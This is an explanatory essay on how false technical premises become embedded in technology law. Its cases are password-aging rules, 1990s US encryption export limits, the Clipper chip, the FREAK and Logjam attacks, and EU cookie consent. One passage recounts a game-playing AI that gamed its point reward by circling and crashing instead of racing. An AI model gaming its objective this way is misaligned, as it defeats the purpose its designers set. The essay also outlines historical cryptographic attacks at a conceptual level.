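# How technical misconceptions become fixed in technology law, and what corrects them

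## What a technical misconception in a law is

Most technology laws depend on a factual assumption about how the technology works. Privacy rules may depend on an assumption about how websites recognise visitors, and export rules on one about how hard a code is to break. If the assumption is false, or later becomes false, the law can burden people lawmakers never meant to regulate, or fail to control what they wanted to control. The law still stays in force until an institution changes it. This has happened several times since the 1990s, and lawmakers now run the same risk with rules on the most capable AI models.

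Password rules are a small example. In March 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the rules now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). One of them, *Controls for identification codes/passwords*, requires companies that use passwords as electronic signatures to ensure that the passwords are "periodically checked, recalled, or revised", and lists "password aging" as one reason. The requirement rests on the assumption that a password becomes less safe with age, so that replacing it on a schedule makes the account safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's technical guidelines, disagrees. NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and then change the old password only slightly, such as by raising a number. NIST's current guideline,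 *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2025), forbids forced periodic changes, whereas its predecessor only advised against them.

An assumption of this kind is a technical premise, a factual assumption about how a technology works or will develop on which a legal rule depends. The FDA's example also contains a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what its authors care about. A password's age stands in for whether a thief has copied it, which nobody can see. The United States once limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys, using key length as a proxy for secrecy, and the amount of computation used to train an AI model now serves as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. Every proxy depends on the technical premise that what is measured tracks what the rule's authors care about.

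### Four things that people confuse

A technical misconception is a technical premise that was already false when the rule was adopted. The password rule is probably based on one. NIST's explanation is about human habits, not the state of computers, so if it is right now, it was very likely right in 1997. The misconception does little damage here because the word "or" in the rule lets a company comply by only checking its passwords.

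A wrong forecast differs from a misconception because nobody could yet say it was false when the law was adopted. In 1992 Congress wrote a detailed royalty scheme for home music copying, expecting digital audio tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, which they did not. One can blame Congress for basing a statute on a prediction, but it had made no factual error about tape recorders that an engineer could have corrected at the hearing.

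Other premises were true when the law was passed but became outdated. The legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the US Radio Act of 1927 as an example. When Congress passed it, the only way to keep two stations from interfering was to put them on different frequencies, so exclusive rights to frequencies were a natural choice. Techniques dating from the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency. An older case is a California provision of 1872, under which the child of a wife living with her husband was conclusively presumed to be his unless he was impotent. That made some sense when there was hardly any other way to rule a husband out. Courts had blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, but the legislature did not let them count against the presumption until 1980. As Bennett Moses points out, lawmakers in such cases may have been slow to act without having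 made a mistake at the start.

A technical misconception is hardest to distinguish from a policy disagreement that one side describes as a mistake. In 2013 the European Commission required energy labels on vacuum cleaners and had manufacturers measure performance with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, sued. It argued that a cleaner loses suction and uses more energy as it fills, so the label would mislead buyers. The General Court of the European Union's *Dyson v Commission* (2018) records the Commission's defence that only the empty test gave results that different laboratories could reproduce. The Commission's regulation had also already scheduled a review of whether partly loaded tests were feasible. The Commission therefore chose a repeatable measurement over a realistic one, and had no false belief about vacuum cleaners. The case also involved a narrower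 factual dispute over whether a reproducible loaded test already existed. Dyson maintained that trials across several laboratories had confirmed one, but a 2015 ruling disagreed and, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) reported, treated the absence of such a test as a good reason for the Commission's choice. Dyson eventually won on a point of law, and the judges never decided who was right about the science.

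These cases can be classified by asking what factual assumption the text depends on, whether that assumption was false and from when, and whether dropping it would better serve the lawmakers' stated purpose.

The restriction to the written purpose matters because a rule can have several purposes. Bennett Moses imagines an official who bans vehicles from a park to reduce noise, which will please park users and so help the official stay in power. A critic who may pick any of these purposes can make almost any rule look like a mistake. Stated purposes can be incomplete or insincere, but holding lawmakers to them at least stops the critic from supplying one. The written purpose of the password rule is the "security and integrity" of passwords, and forced changes work against it.

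### Rules that cover too much or too little

The park example comes from a 1958 article by the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, quoted in the course notes in Harvard's *Legal Theory*. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". The American lawyer Lon Fuller replied by challenging the core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Fuller asked whether the rule would stop a group of patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule wanted to keep out a monument.

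Better definitions do not remove Fuller's difficulty. *The "No Vehicles in the Park" riddle solved by the U.S. Code* (Blackman, 2010) mockingly offers the US Code's definition of "vehicle" as the answer. That definition covers every "artificial contrivance" that can carry something or someone over land, including baby carriages, skateboards and wheelchairs. It removes the doubt about what the word means but makes the rule a worse fit for any sensible purpose a park rule could have.

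Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. If the park authority's only aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, a ban on vehicles is over-inclusive, since it shuts out bicycles. If the aim is to stop loud music, the ban is under-inclusive, since people can carry a speaker in by hand. Most rules are both at once, often deliberately. Schauer's 1991 example is the 55 mile-an-hour speed limit. Legislators know that some people drive safely at 65 and others dangerously at 40, but drivers and police can apply "55" far more easily than "drive safely".

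A poor fit between a rule and its purpose therefore doesn't prove a misconception. Legislators who vote for a speed limit of 55 know that danger doesn't begin at 56. According to Bennett Moses, a poor fit that drafters could have considered when they wrote the rule is usually a deliberate trade for clarity, speed or compromise, but a new technology can upset that trade later. Bennett Moses imagines a silent "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, which the park rule bans for no reason, and a loud, dirty "hover car" that passes above the park, which the rule arguably doesn't cover.

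### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, describes these ideas in the terms of AI safety research. It distinguishes what a system's designers want (the ideal specification), what they build in (the design specification) and how the system behaves (the revealed specification). Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and revealed specifications. In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would come from finishing the race. The program learned to score more by circling forever, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

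A legal rule has the same three layers: its purpose, its text with the proxies it uses, and its effect once courts and officials have interpreted and enforced it. Governance misspecification occurs when reliance on a proxy causes the rule's effect to fail its purpose. The article's clearest example is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. The missiles were lawful because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once, but they still let the Soviet Union strike from space and avoid American early-warning radar. A 1979 agreement closed the gap by naming "fractional orbital missiles".

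Over- and under-inclusiveness compare a rule's wording with its purpose. The misspecification account usefully adds the third layer, the rule's effects in practice, because the same wording can work well or badly depending on who applies it. A court may read an overbroad statute so narrowly that it does little harm, and a sensible text may fail because a regulated company redesigns its product around the proxy.

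Misspecification is too broad a concept for finding errors, though, because it covers misconceptions, wrong forecasts, outdated premises and careless drafting, which call for different remedies. An expert witness can prevent a misconception, but only later revision can fix an outdated premise. The article's evidence is a set of chosen case studies, with no comparison of how often rules outside emerging technology go wrong. It supports the claim that misspecification happens and can do serious damage, but gives little indication of how often it happens.

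It recommends avoiding proxies where a direct rule will do, writing a rule's purpose into its text, reviewing rules periodically and updating them quickly. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality.

### Technology-neutral drafting and its limits

A law can contain a technical premise even if it names no technology. Lawmakers are usually advised to regulate the result and let engineers choose the means. Bennett Moses tests this advice on a rule that all vehicles must have ABS brakes, which keep wheels from locking. The rule favours one product over any equally good rival. A neutral version would require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road with a given depth of water. That treats all existing brakes alike, but it is still based on the premise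 that safety comes from stopping quickly. A car with mediocre brakes could fail the test and yet save as many lives as one that passes, because it bounces harmlessly off people or its radar spots hazards much earlier.

A more general law could regulate harmful collisions, but someone could still imagine a vehicle that the collision test does not fit. A rule as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" would never become obsolete, but car makers would not know how to follow it. Some goals do work as very general rules (Bennett Moses mentions limits on the accumulation of market power), but most need more specific rules that people can apply, and those rules depend on a premise about the technology.

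Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, add that technology-neutral rules shift power to the judges, prosecutors and companies who later interpret them, and that vaguer rules shift more of it. They also find hidden assumptions in rules that name no technology. Required rest breaks for truck drivers, for example, assume a driver who gets tired. Technology-specific rules have an often overlooked advantage, which is that a mistake in a rule about telephones stops mattering when people stop using telephones. But such rules can still apply after the technology has changed, as with New York's requirement that public passenger elevators have a seat for the operator.

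Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality has to be a property of the whole legal system, since no single statute can have it. The paper recommends that legislatures set fairly general goals and leave the details to agencies, which can revise them faster, that judges read rules in the light of their purposes, and that law reform bodies watch for rules whose reasons no longer apply. This advice is partly out of date because it relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. American agencies can still rewrite their own rules, but they have less room to make up for a statute's bad wording through interpretation.

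### How each kind of legal text changes

If the system has to do the correcting, a great deal depends on where the false premise sits.

A technical misconception in a US statute is hard to correct because an amendment must go through the same process as the original law. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must override a veto. Courts can read the words narrowly or strike them down as unconstitutional, but they cannot rewrite them. Congress can make later corrections easier by leaving the details to an agency, or by adding a sunset clause that ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it.

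A US agency rule is easier to change than a statute. The agency publishes a draft, considers public comments, publishes the final rule and normally waits 30 days before it takes effect. Changing a rule means repeating this process, which lawyers call notice and comment. An agency with "good cause" can skip steps, or it can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Commerce Department did this in October 2023, when it closed a gap in its limits on chip exports to China with a rule that took effect within a week. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies that rely too heavily on these shortcuts invite lawsuits. The shortcuts don't help if the misconception is in the statute, because an agency can't change a statute.

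Official guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads a rule or recommends good practice, is the quickest to change because the agency can usually publish a new version. Guidance does not bind the public the way a rule does, and changing it does not change the rule's text. NIST's guideline used to advise against forced password changes and now forbids them, but the FDA's rule still mentions password aging.

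In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on its text. The result may be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which sets a goal that each state must write into its own law. Correcting either usually takes a new proposal and a new agreement. If the law is a directive, the member states must then amend their national versions too, so correcting a mistaken premise may mean changing the law in 27 countries.

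An EU law can empower the Commission to settle details through delegated acts, which are binding measures that supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) describes the steps for an energy label: a market study, work on test methods, consultation, an impact assessment, publication of a draft for comment, a notice to the World Trade Organization and a meeting with national experts. The Commission then adopts the act, which enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects. This process is lighter than legislation, but the labels revised in 2019 still took four to five years.

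Dyson won its challenge to the EU's vacuum cleaner label because the label was set by a delegated act, which could not override an essential element of its parent directive. The directive entitled buyers to information on energy consumption "during use". In 2017 the EU's higher court held that this was an essential element, a political choice the Commission had no power to set aside, and that tests had to use a receptacle filled to some level. In 2018 the General Court annulled the whole act because everything on the label came from tests with an empty receptacle. The judges added that if no valid test with a loaded receptacle existed, the Commission could have proposed an amendment to the directive. As of June 2026 the Commission was still preparing a replacement, so vacuum cleaners had been sold without an energy label for more than seven years.

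International control lists are slower to correct in another way. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty states agree on a common list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses whose export they will control. They change the list by consensus, so one government can block a correction that all the others want. The list has no legal force of its own, so each state puts it into national law. Even after the members agree to remove an error, exporters remain bound by it until their own government acts.

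## Encryption export limits and what they left behind

For several years in the 1990s, American companies could freely export ordinary encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The government stopped limiting key length in January 2000. By then, a small nonprofit had built a machine that could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

### Key length and exhaustive search

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the kind of encryption that the 40-bit limit covered, the sender and receiver share a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key until readable text comes out, a method called exhaustive search or brute force. If a cipher has no flaw that allows a shortcut, this is the best attack, and the length of the key determines how long it takes.

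A key of n bits can take 2^n values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. The time also depends on the attacker's equipment. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group known as EFF, unveiled a machine for attacking the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second, and Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account of its design, gives more than 92 billion. At 90 billion keys a second, the sums are:

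- 40-bit keys: 1.1 trillion ÷ 90 billion ≈ 12 seconds
- 56-bit keys: 72 quadrillion ÷ 90 billion ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

Finding the right key takes, on average, half as long as trying every key. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 10^20 years.

In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee estimated that the computing speed a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, which makes trying every possible key about 1,000 times easier every 15 years. Each doubling takes one bit of strength away from a fixed limit on key length.

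Public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a shared key over an open line, needs much longer keys than DES to give the same protection. This is because RSA, the best-known public-key method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and mathematicians can do that far faster than by trying every possibility. The committee thought that an RSA key of about 1,024 bits would suit a 56-bit DES key.

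### How 40 bits became the limit

American law treated encryption as a weapon by placing it on the Munitions List, which the State Department kept under the Arms Export Control Act. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that even offering free encryption software for download required an arms control licence. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but until 1983 a company needed a separate licence for every export.

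In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on mass-market software that used RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 ciphers. Software with 40-bit keys would move automatically to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, which exporters could generally ship without prior approval. The State Department also required that users be unable to alter the encryption and that any public key protecting the exchange of the 40-bit keys have at most 512 bits. To check a product, the department sent the software company test data and a random key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct one.

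The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many outside observers believed that the government approved for export only encryption that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could easily break. The committee pointed out that if buyers reasoned this way, no strength the government approved could satisfy them.

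The way the State Department published its conditions helped keep the limit at 40 bits. They appeared in October 1992 in *Defense Trade News*, a department newsletter, rather than in the Federal Register, where agencies publish draft rules. The department could therefore change them without a formal public comment procedure. In principle this made the limit easy to correct, but only officials could start a change, and no comment procedure required them to explain the number or answer objections to it.

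Exporters of encryption that stayed on the Munitions List also lacked protections that came with the Commerce Department's list. The Commerce Department had to review its list periodically and consider whether foreign companies already sold equivalent goods, and exporters could challenge its licensing decisions before a judge. The State Department, which ran the Munitions List, had neither duty, and judges could not review its licensing decisions. In 1996 the National Research Council observed that the export rules had not changed significantly for four years, long enough for several generations of software.

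### What the limit assumed

The export rules depended on the premise that a government can keep strong encryption from crossing its border. This was realistic for hardware, since officials can control encryption devices much as they do other military equipment. Software is harder to stop. A floppy disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other, the program can be sent over a telephone line, and anyone abroad who has one copy can make more. By March 1996, the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, had already said in 1993 that it was impractical to control computers sold in ordinary shops, and the committee saw no real difference between those computers and products with encryption.

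Yet the committee found that the controls had worked to some extent. American companies made most of the world's popular software, and few foreign companies sold general-purpose programs with encryption built in. Many of the foreign products on the Trusted Information Systems list were separate security programs, and some were poor, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. The committee could not say how much the controls had delayed the use of encryption abroad, because few Americans used it either, though no law stopped them. The controls did not affect the major powers, which used their own ciphers.

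Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run whatever they did. After talking with officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed, since a company that wanted a licence had to show officials its product. According to the Council, national security officials also valued the Munitions List because it let them judge exports case by case and keep their reasons secret.

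If the export limits were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, the existence of foreign products does not prove a misconception, because a leaky control can still slow that spread. The dispute is then about whether the delay justified the harm, some of which fell on Americans. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops, but limited the version on its website to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the downloadable version. The rule was therefore over-inclusive, since it was aimed at foreign intelligence targets but also weakened protection for Americans.

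The rules also treated computer code as a device, listing software alongside encryption "devices" and "components". That fits a finished program, which a buyer installs and runs, better than it fits source code, which programmers write and other programmers read. The State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a book containing the source code of encryption algorithms, but not a diskette containing the same code.

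Finally, the limit depended on the false premise that a fixed key length would stay meaningful. People could already predict in 1992 that 40-bit keys would provide less protection every year. Officials probably knew this, but the rule still relied on the premise because it included no procedure for raising the limit.

Public tests soon exposed the weakness. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took eight days to decrypt a message sent to Netscape's online shop under 40-bit encryption, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours.

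### The expert report

The National Research Council's committee published its advice in May 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings. This mattered because critics of encryption policy were commonly told that they would think differently if they knew the secrets. Kenneth Dam, the committee's chairman, told a reporter that the briefings had helped but "didn't affect our recommendations", according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*.

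The committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easily exportable immediately, provided that companies gave the government their technical specifications in confidence. It also advised the government to raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Periodic increases would have removed the assumption that a fixed limit could last, which a single increase to 56 bits would have left in place.

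The committee's forecast shows why the periodic increases mattered more. It judged that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could keep up brute-force attacks on it. EFF broke a DES message 26 months later on a budget of less than $250,000. The committee had allowed for faster computers, but it started from the speed of a workstation and expected special equipment to be expensive to design. The student's graphics computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, searching all 56-bit keys would take about 2,700 years. EFF's machine had some 37,000 small search units on custom chips, all working at once. It tested about 100,000 times as many keys a second for roughly three times the price, although the two machines attacked different ciphers.

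In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore said the Clinton administration would loosen export rules only if industry accepted key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key and gives it to police who have a warrant. The committee had called key escrow unproven and advised the government not to promote it aggressively. The government's first attempt at it had already gone badly.

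### The Clipper chip

The administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. AT&T had been about to sell a telephone device that encrypted calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA drew up an alternative that AT&T agreed to use. The chip had a strong 80-bit cipher called Skipjack and a built-in way for the government to read what the chip encrypted. Companies would be free to export it.

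At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. The call's key was encrypted with a second key unique to the chip, and two government agencies each held one part of that second key. Police with a warrant would intercept the field, read the serial number, obtain both parts from the agencies, and recover the call's key. To stop people from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

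Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested how the chip checked that a field was valid. The NSA had given him a computer card with a version of the chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's serial number or unique key, so it could verify only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed random fields to a chip until it accepted one, which took about that many tries, and then send that field with the call. The two parties would still have Skipjack's full protection, but the police would recover nothing useful from the field.

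Blaze's finding reached the front page in June 1994. The New York Times (1994) quoted Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate Clipper, who did not think the flaw undermined it. NIST (1994) stressed in its reply that companies and individuals could choose whether to use key escrow. The reply was accurate, but it pointed to a larger problem, because a criminal could avoid key escrow without Blaze's trick by buying a different product.

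Blaze doubts that his paper decided the matter. He thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum, because a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves and because Clipper required a special chip at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip. The government let the chip fade away but kept the idea under the name "key recovery", and from 1996 it offered easier exports to companies that adopted it. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of this policy admitted that strong products without key recovery existed, but argued that few people used them and that later products with key recovery would displace them.

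### The cracking machine

EFF built its machine to disprove official claims. According to EFF, officials had said that governments could not decrypt messages protected by DES, or that decrypting a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. EFF built the machine in less than a year from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 it won a public contest by breaking a DES message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. EFF's *Cracking DES* recounts that in January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet together broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

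Cryptographers had warned since the 1970s that DES keys were too short. The security expert Bruce Schneier said at the time that they had known for years that a machine like EFF's was possible, and that the news was how cheap it was. EFF's demonstration mattered because defenders of the export limit had relied on claims about cost, which outsiders could test without access to secrets. EFF published the full design so others could check it, but only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules.

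Later in 1998 the administration allowed companies to export 56-bit products after a single government review and stopped requiring them to promise key recovery. EFF had just shown that 56-bit encryption was weak.

### The courts

Lawsuits challenged the premise that code is a device. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, argued that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint because they required him to get the government's permission before he spoke. US courts seldom allow prior restraints. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that a federal court in California ruled for him, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's, and that two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in May 1999. They found that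 officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and that the rules set no firm deadlines and gave applicants no right to go to court. Because the judges could not separate the parts of the rules, their decision also covered finished programs and hardware.

The dissenting judge answered that most people use source code to protect their communications, not to express ideas, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. An Ohio court had taken the same view in 1998, when it ruled against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department had told him that he needed a licence to export the programs, but not to export a textbook chapter containing encryption code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the Ohio ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should still consider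 what the code can do when judging the government's reasons for regulating it.

Neither case ended with a final ruling against the controls. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could hear the case, then sent it back to the original three judges once the government had issued new rules. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. Junger's case went back to the lower court, which also had to consider the new rules. The lawsuits may have helped persuade the government to loosen the rules on source code, but industry was pressing for the same change, and the order of events isn't enough to tell which was decisive.

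Karn's case shows that a court may be willing to do little to test a rule's factual premise. Karn argued that the algorithms on his diskette were already widely available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. The judge called this a foreign policy dispute and "not one into which this Court can or will delve". After the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, the court did order a hearing on whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially for someone who wanted a working program, a factual question that bore directly on whether the rule made sense.

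### Congress and the new rules

Congress never passed a law to correct the limits. In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell proposed moving all mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department's list. Her bill failed, but it led to a government study of the foreign market, released in January 1996. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act of 1999 would have allowed the export of most encryption after a 15-day review, and it had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees then reported conflicting versions, two of which would have allowed strict controls, and the House never voted on the bill. The administration opposed it until its own change of policy made the bill unnecessary.

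The administration made that change through a series of Commerce Department rules.

| Date | Key length that companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software using RC2 or RC4 |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits, or any length with key recovery | Makers of 56-bit products without key recovery had to promise to develop it within two years |
| 1998 | 56 bits, or longer for some buyers such as insurers and medical users | One government review, and no exports to embargoed or terrorist-listed countries |
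| January 2000 | Any length | One technical review, no exports to seven listed countries, and limits on sales to foreign governments |

In late 1996 the government moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List, as critics had long wanted, but it carried over many of the old conditions. The availability of similar products abroad still did not count in an exporter's favour, although that protection had been one of the main attractions of moving to the Commerce Department's list. The Justice Department also gained a vote on export policy.

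The administration announced its new encryption export policy in September 1999 and issued draft rules, but postponed the final version when companies, privacy groups and internet advocates objected. Before issuing the final rules in January 2000, it widened the exception for source code and broadened the definition of retail products. The president of Trusted Information Systems had testified to Congress about the availability of encryption abroad in October 1993, so the premise that encryption could be contained at the border took at least six years to correct.

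International rules, by contrast, tightened for a time. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, although their earlier list had not controlled mass-market encryption software.

Blaze offers some evidence on whether the feared harm followed. The US government reported 3,194 legal wiretaps for 2010. Police encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that investigators had learned to get messages from the computers at either end of a conversation, where the messages are not encrypted. These figures cover criminal investigations, so they do not show what intelligence agencies lost abroad, and foreign intelligence was the main reason for the export limits.

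### What stayed behind

The January 2000 rules replaced most licences with paperwork. Companies had to report many exports of products with keys longer than 64 bits after shipping. In 2025 the Commerce Department still required some exporters to file a yearly list of their encryption products and others to report their sales twice a year.

The old limits also survived inside software. In the 1990s Netscape created SSL, a protocol that secures connections between browsers and websites, and engineers later developed it into the TLS standard. So that American companies could export products that used it, SSL included "export" settings with deliberately weak keys. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), these settings were still in TLS 1.0 when it became a standard in 1999. The next version of TLS advised against them, but programmers left the old code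 in place so that new programs could still connect to old ones. By 2015 experts believed that almost no servers still offered export encryption, according to cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Attack of the week* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015).

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2015) reports tests of eight TLS programs, seven of them mainstream and one a research program. The researchers sent each program messages in an order that the standard forbids. A correct program should refuse such a sequence, but six of the eight had serious flaws, one of which made possible an attack that the researchers named FREAK.

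FREAK requires an attacker who can intercept the connection between a browser and a website. When the browser requests normal RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to one for export encryption. If the website still supports that setting, it sends back a 512-bit RSA key with a valid signature. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request one, but browsers with the flaw accepted it. The attacker then factors the key, which by 2015 took a few hours on rented computers, and can read or alter everything that follows. Many servers reused the same weak key for days, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result on many connections.

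Export RSA keys were 512 bits long, matching the cap on public keys in the State Department's 1992 newsletter. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that, in scans of the internet, 26.3 per cent of all servers offering secure web connections still accepted these keys on the day researchers announced FREAK, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domain names. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that the NSA's own public website was vulnerable and that researchers broke its key for about $100.

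*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), also first published in 2015, describes a second attack, Logjam, on the Diffie-Hellman method. In Diffie-Hellman, two computers agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers that they calculate from a shared large prime. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. In TLS, the server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature does not cover which setting the server has chosen. An attacker could therefore pass off an export-strength exchange as a normal one. Browsers at the time accepted the short prime, so the attack did not need a programming error in the browser.

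A 512-bit exchange takes far too long to break from scratch during a live connection. However, most of the calculation depends only on the prime, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. The more common one was built into many versions of Apache, a popular program for running websites. The researchers spent about a week on each prime, and could then break individual connections in about 70 seconds. In March 2015 they scanned the million most popular domains and found that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among them were open to the attack.

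The export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also depended on careless programming, and both attacks depended on engineers keeping the old settings long after the law had stopped requiring them. An attacker also had to sit between the victim and the website, which, as Virus Bulletin noted, suited intelligence agencies better than ordinary criminals. But without the 1992 limits the weak settings would probably not have existed, and repealing the limits did not remove them from products already in use. Browser and server companies had to do that, and the main browsers began rejecting short Diffie-Hellman primes in 2015, fifteen years after the government had stopped limiting key length.

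## Cookie consent: a rule about storing data on a device

In the European Union, a website must get a visitor's consent before it stores information on the visitor's device or reads information already there, unless it must do so to provide something the visitor asked for. Lawmakers adopted this rule in 2009 with cookies in mind, and most Europeans know it from the banners that cover web pages. One attempt to replace the rule has failed, and the EU institutions are now working on another.

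### How websites recognise visitors

The protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages keeps no record of earlier requests, so a site cannot use it to tell which requests come from the same visitor. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, invented the cookie so that an online shop could remember what was in a customer's basket. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website sends along with a page. The browser stores the text and returns it with every later request to the same site. If the text contains a unique number, the site can recognise the browser.

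Most pages also load material from other companies, which can set cookies too. Suppose a news site carries an advertisement from another company's server. The browser requests the advertisement directly from that server, usually identifying the page the reader is on, and the server sends back a cookie with a unique number. If the reader then opens a pharmacy's site that uses the same advertising company, the browser returns the number, and the company learns that the same person read the article and looked at the medicine. A company present on thousands of sites can build a browsing history this way without learning the reader's name. These are called third-party cookies because they come from neither the reader nor the site being visited.

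Fingerprinting does the same job as a cookie without storing anything on the device. A script reads details from the browser such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the way it draws graphics, and the combination is often rare enough to identify one browser. In 2010 Peter Eckersley of EFF collected fingerprints from about 470,000 browsers and found that 84 per cent were unique, but his visitors had come to a site about privacy and weren't typical. In 2018 Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected about two million fingerprints from visitors to a popular French website, and only a third were unique. Fingerprinting is therefore less reliable than a cookie, but people can't delete a fingerprint.

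### From a right to refuse to prior consent

The cookie rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's 2002 law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. In November 2001 the European Parliament voted to require consent before a website could place a cookie. Advertisers campaigned against the requirement, and most national governments did not want it either. The final text required websites only to give "clear and comprehensive information" and offer a right to refuse, so a site could place the cookie first and explain in its privacy policy how to remove it.

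Parliament got its consent requirement in 2009, when the EU revised its telecoms laws. The new text allows storage or access only if the user "has given his or her consent" after being informed. It kept two exemptions from 2002, for storage used solely to transmit a communication and for storage strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested.

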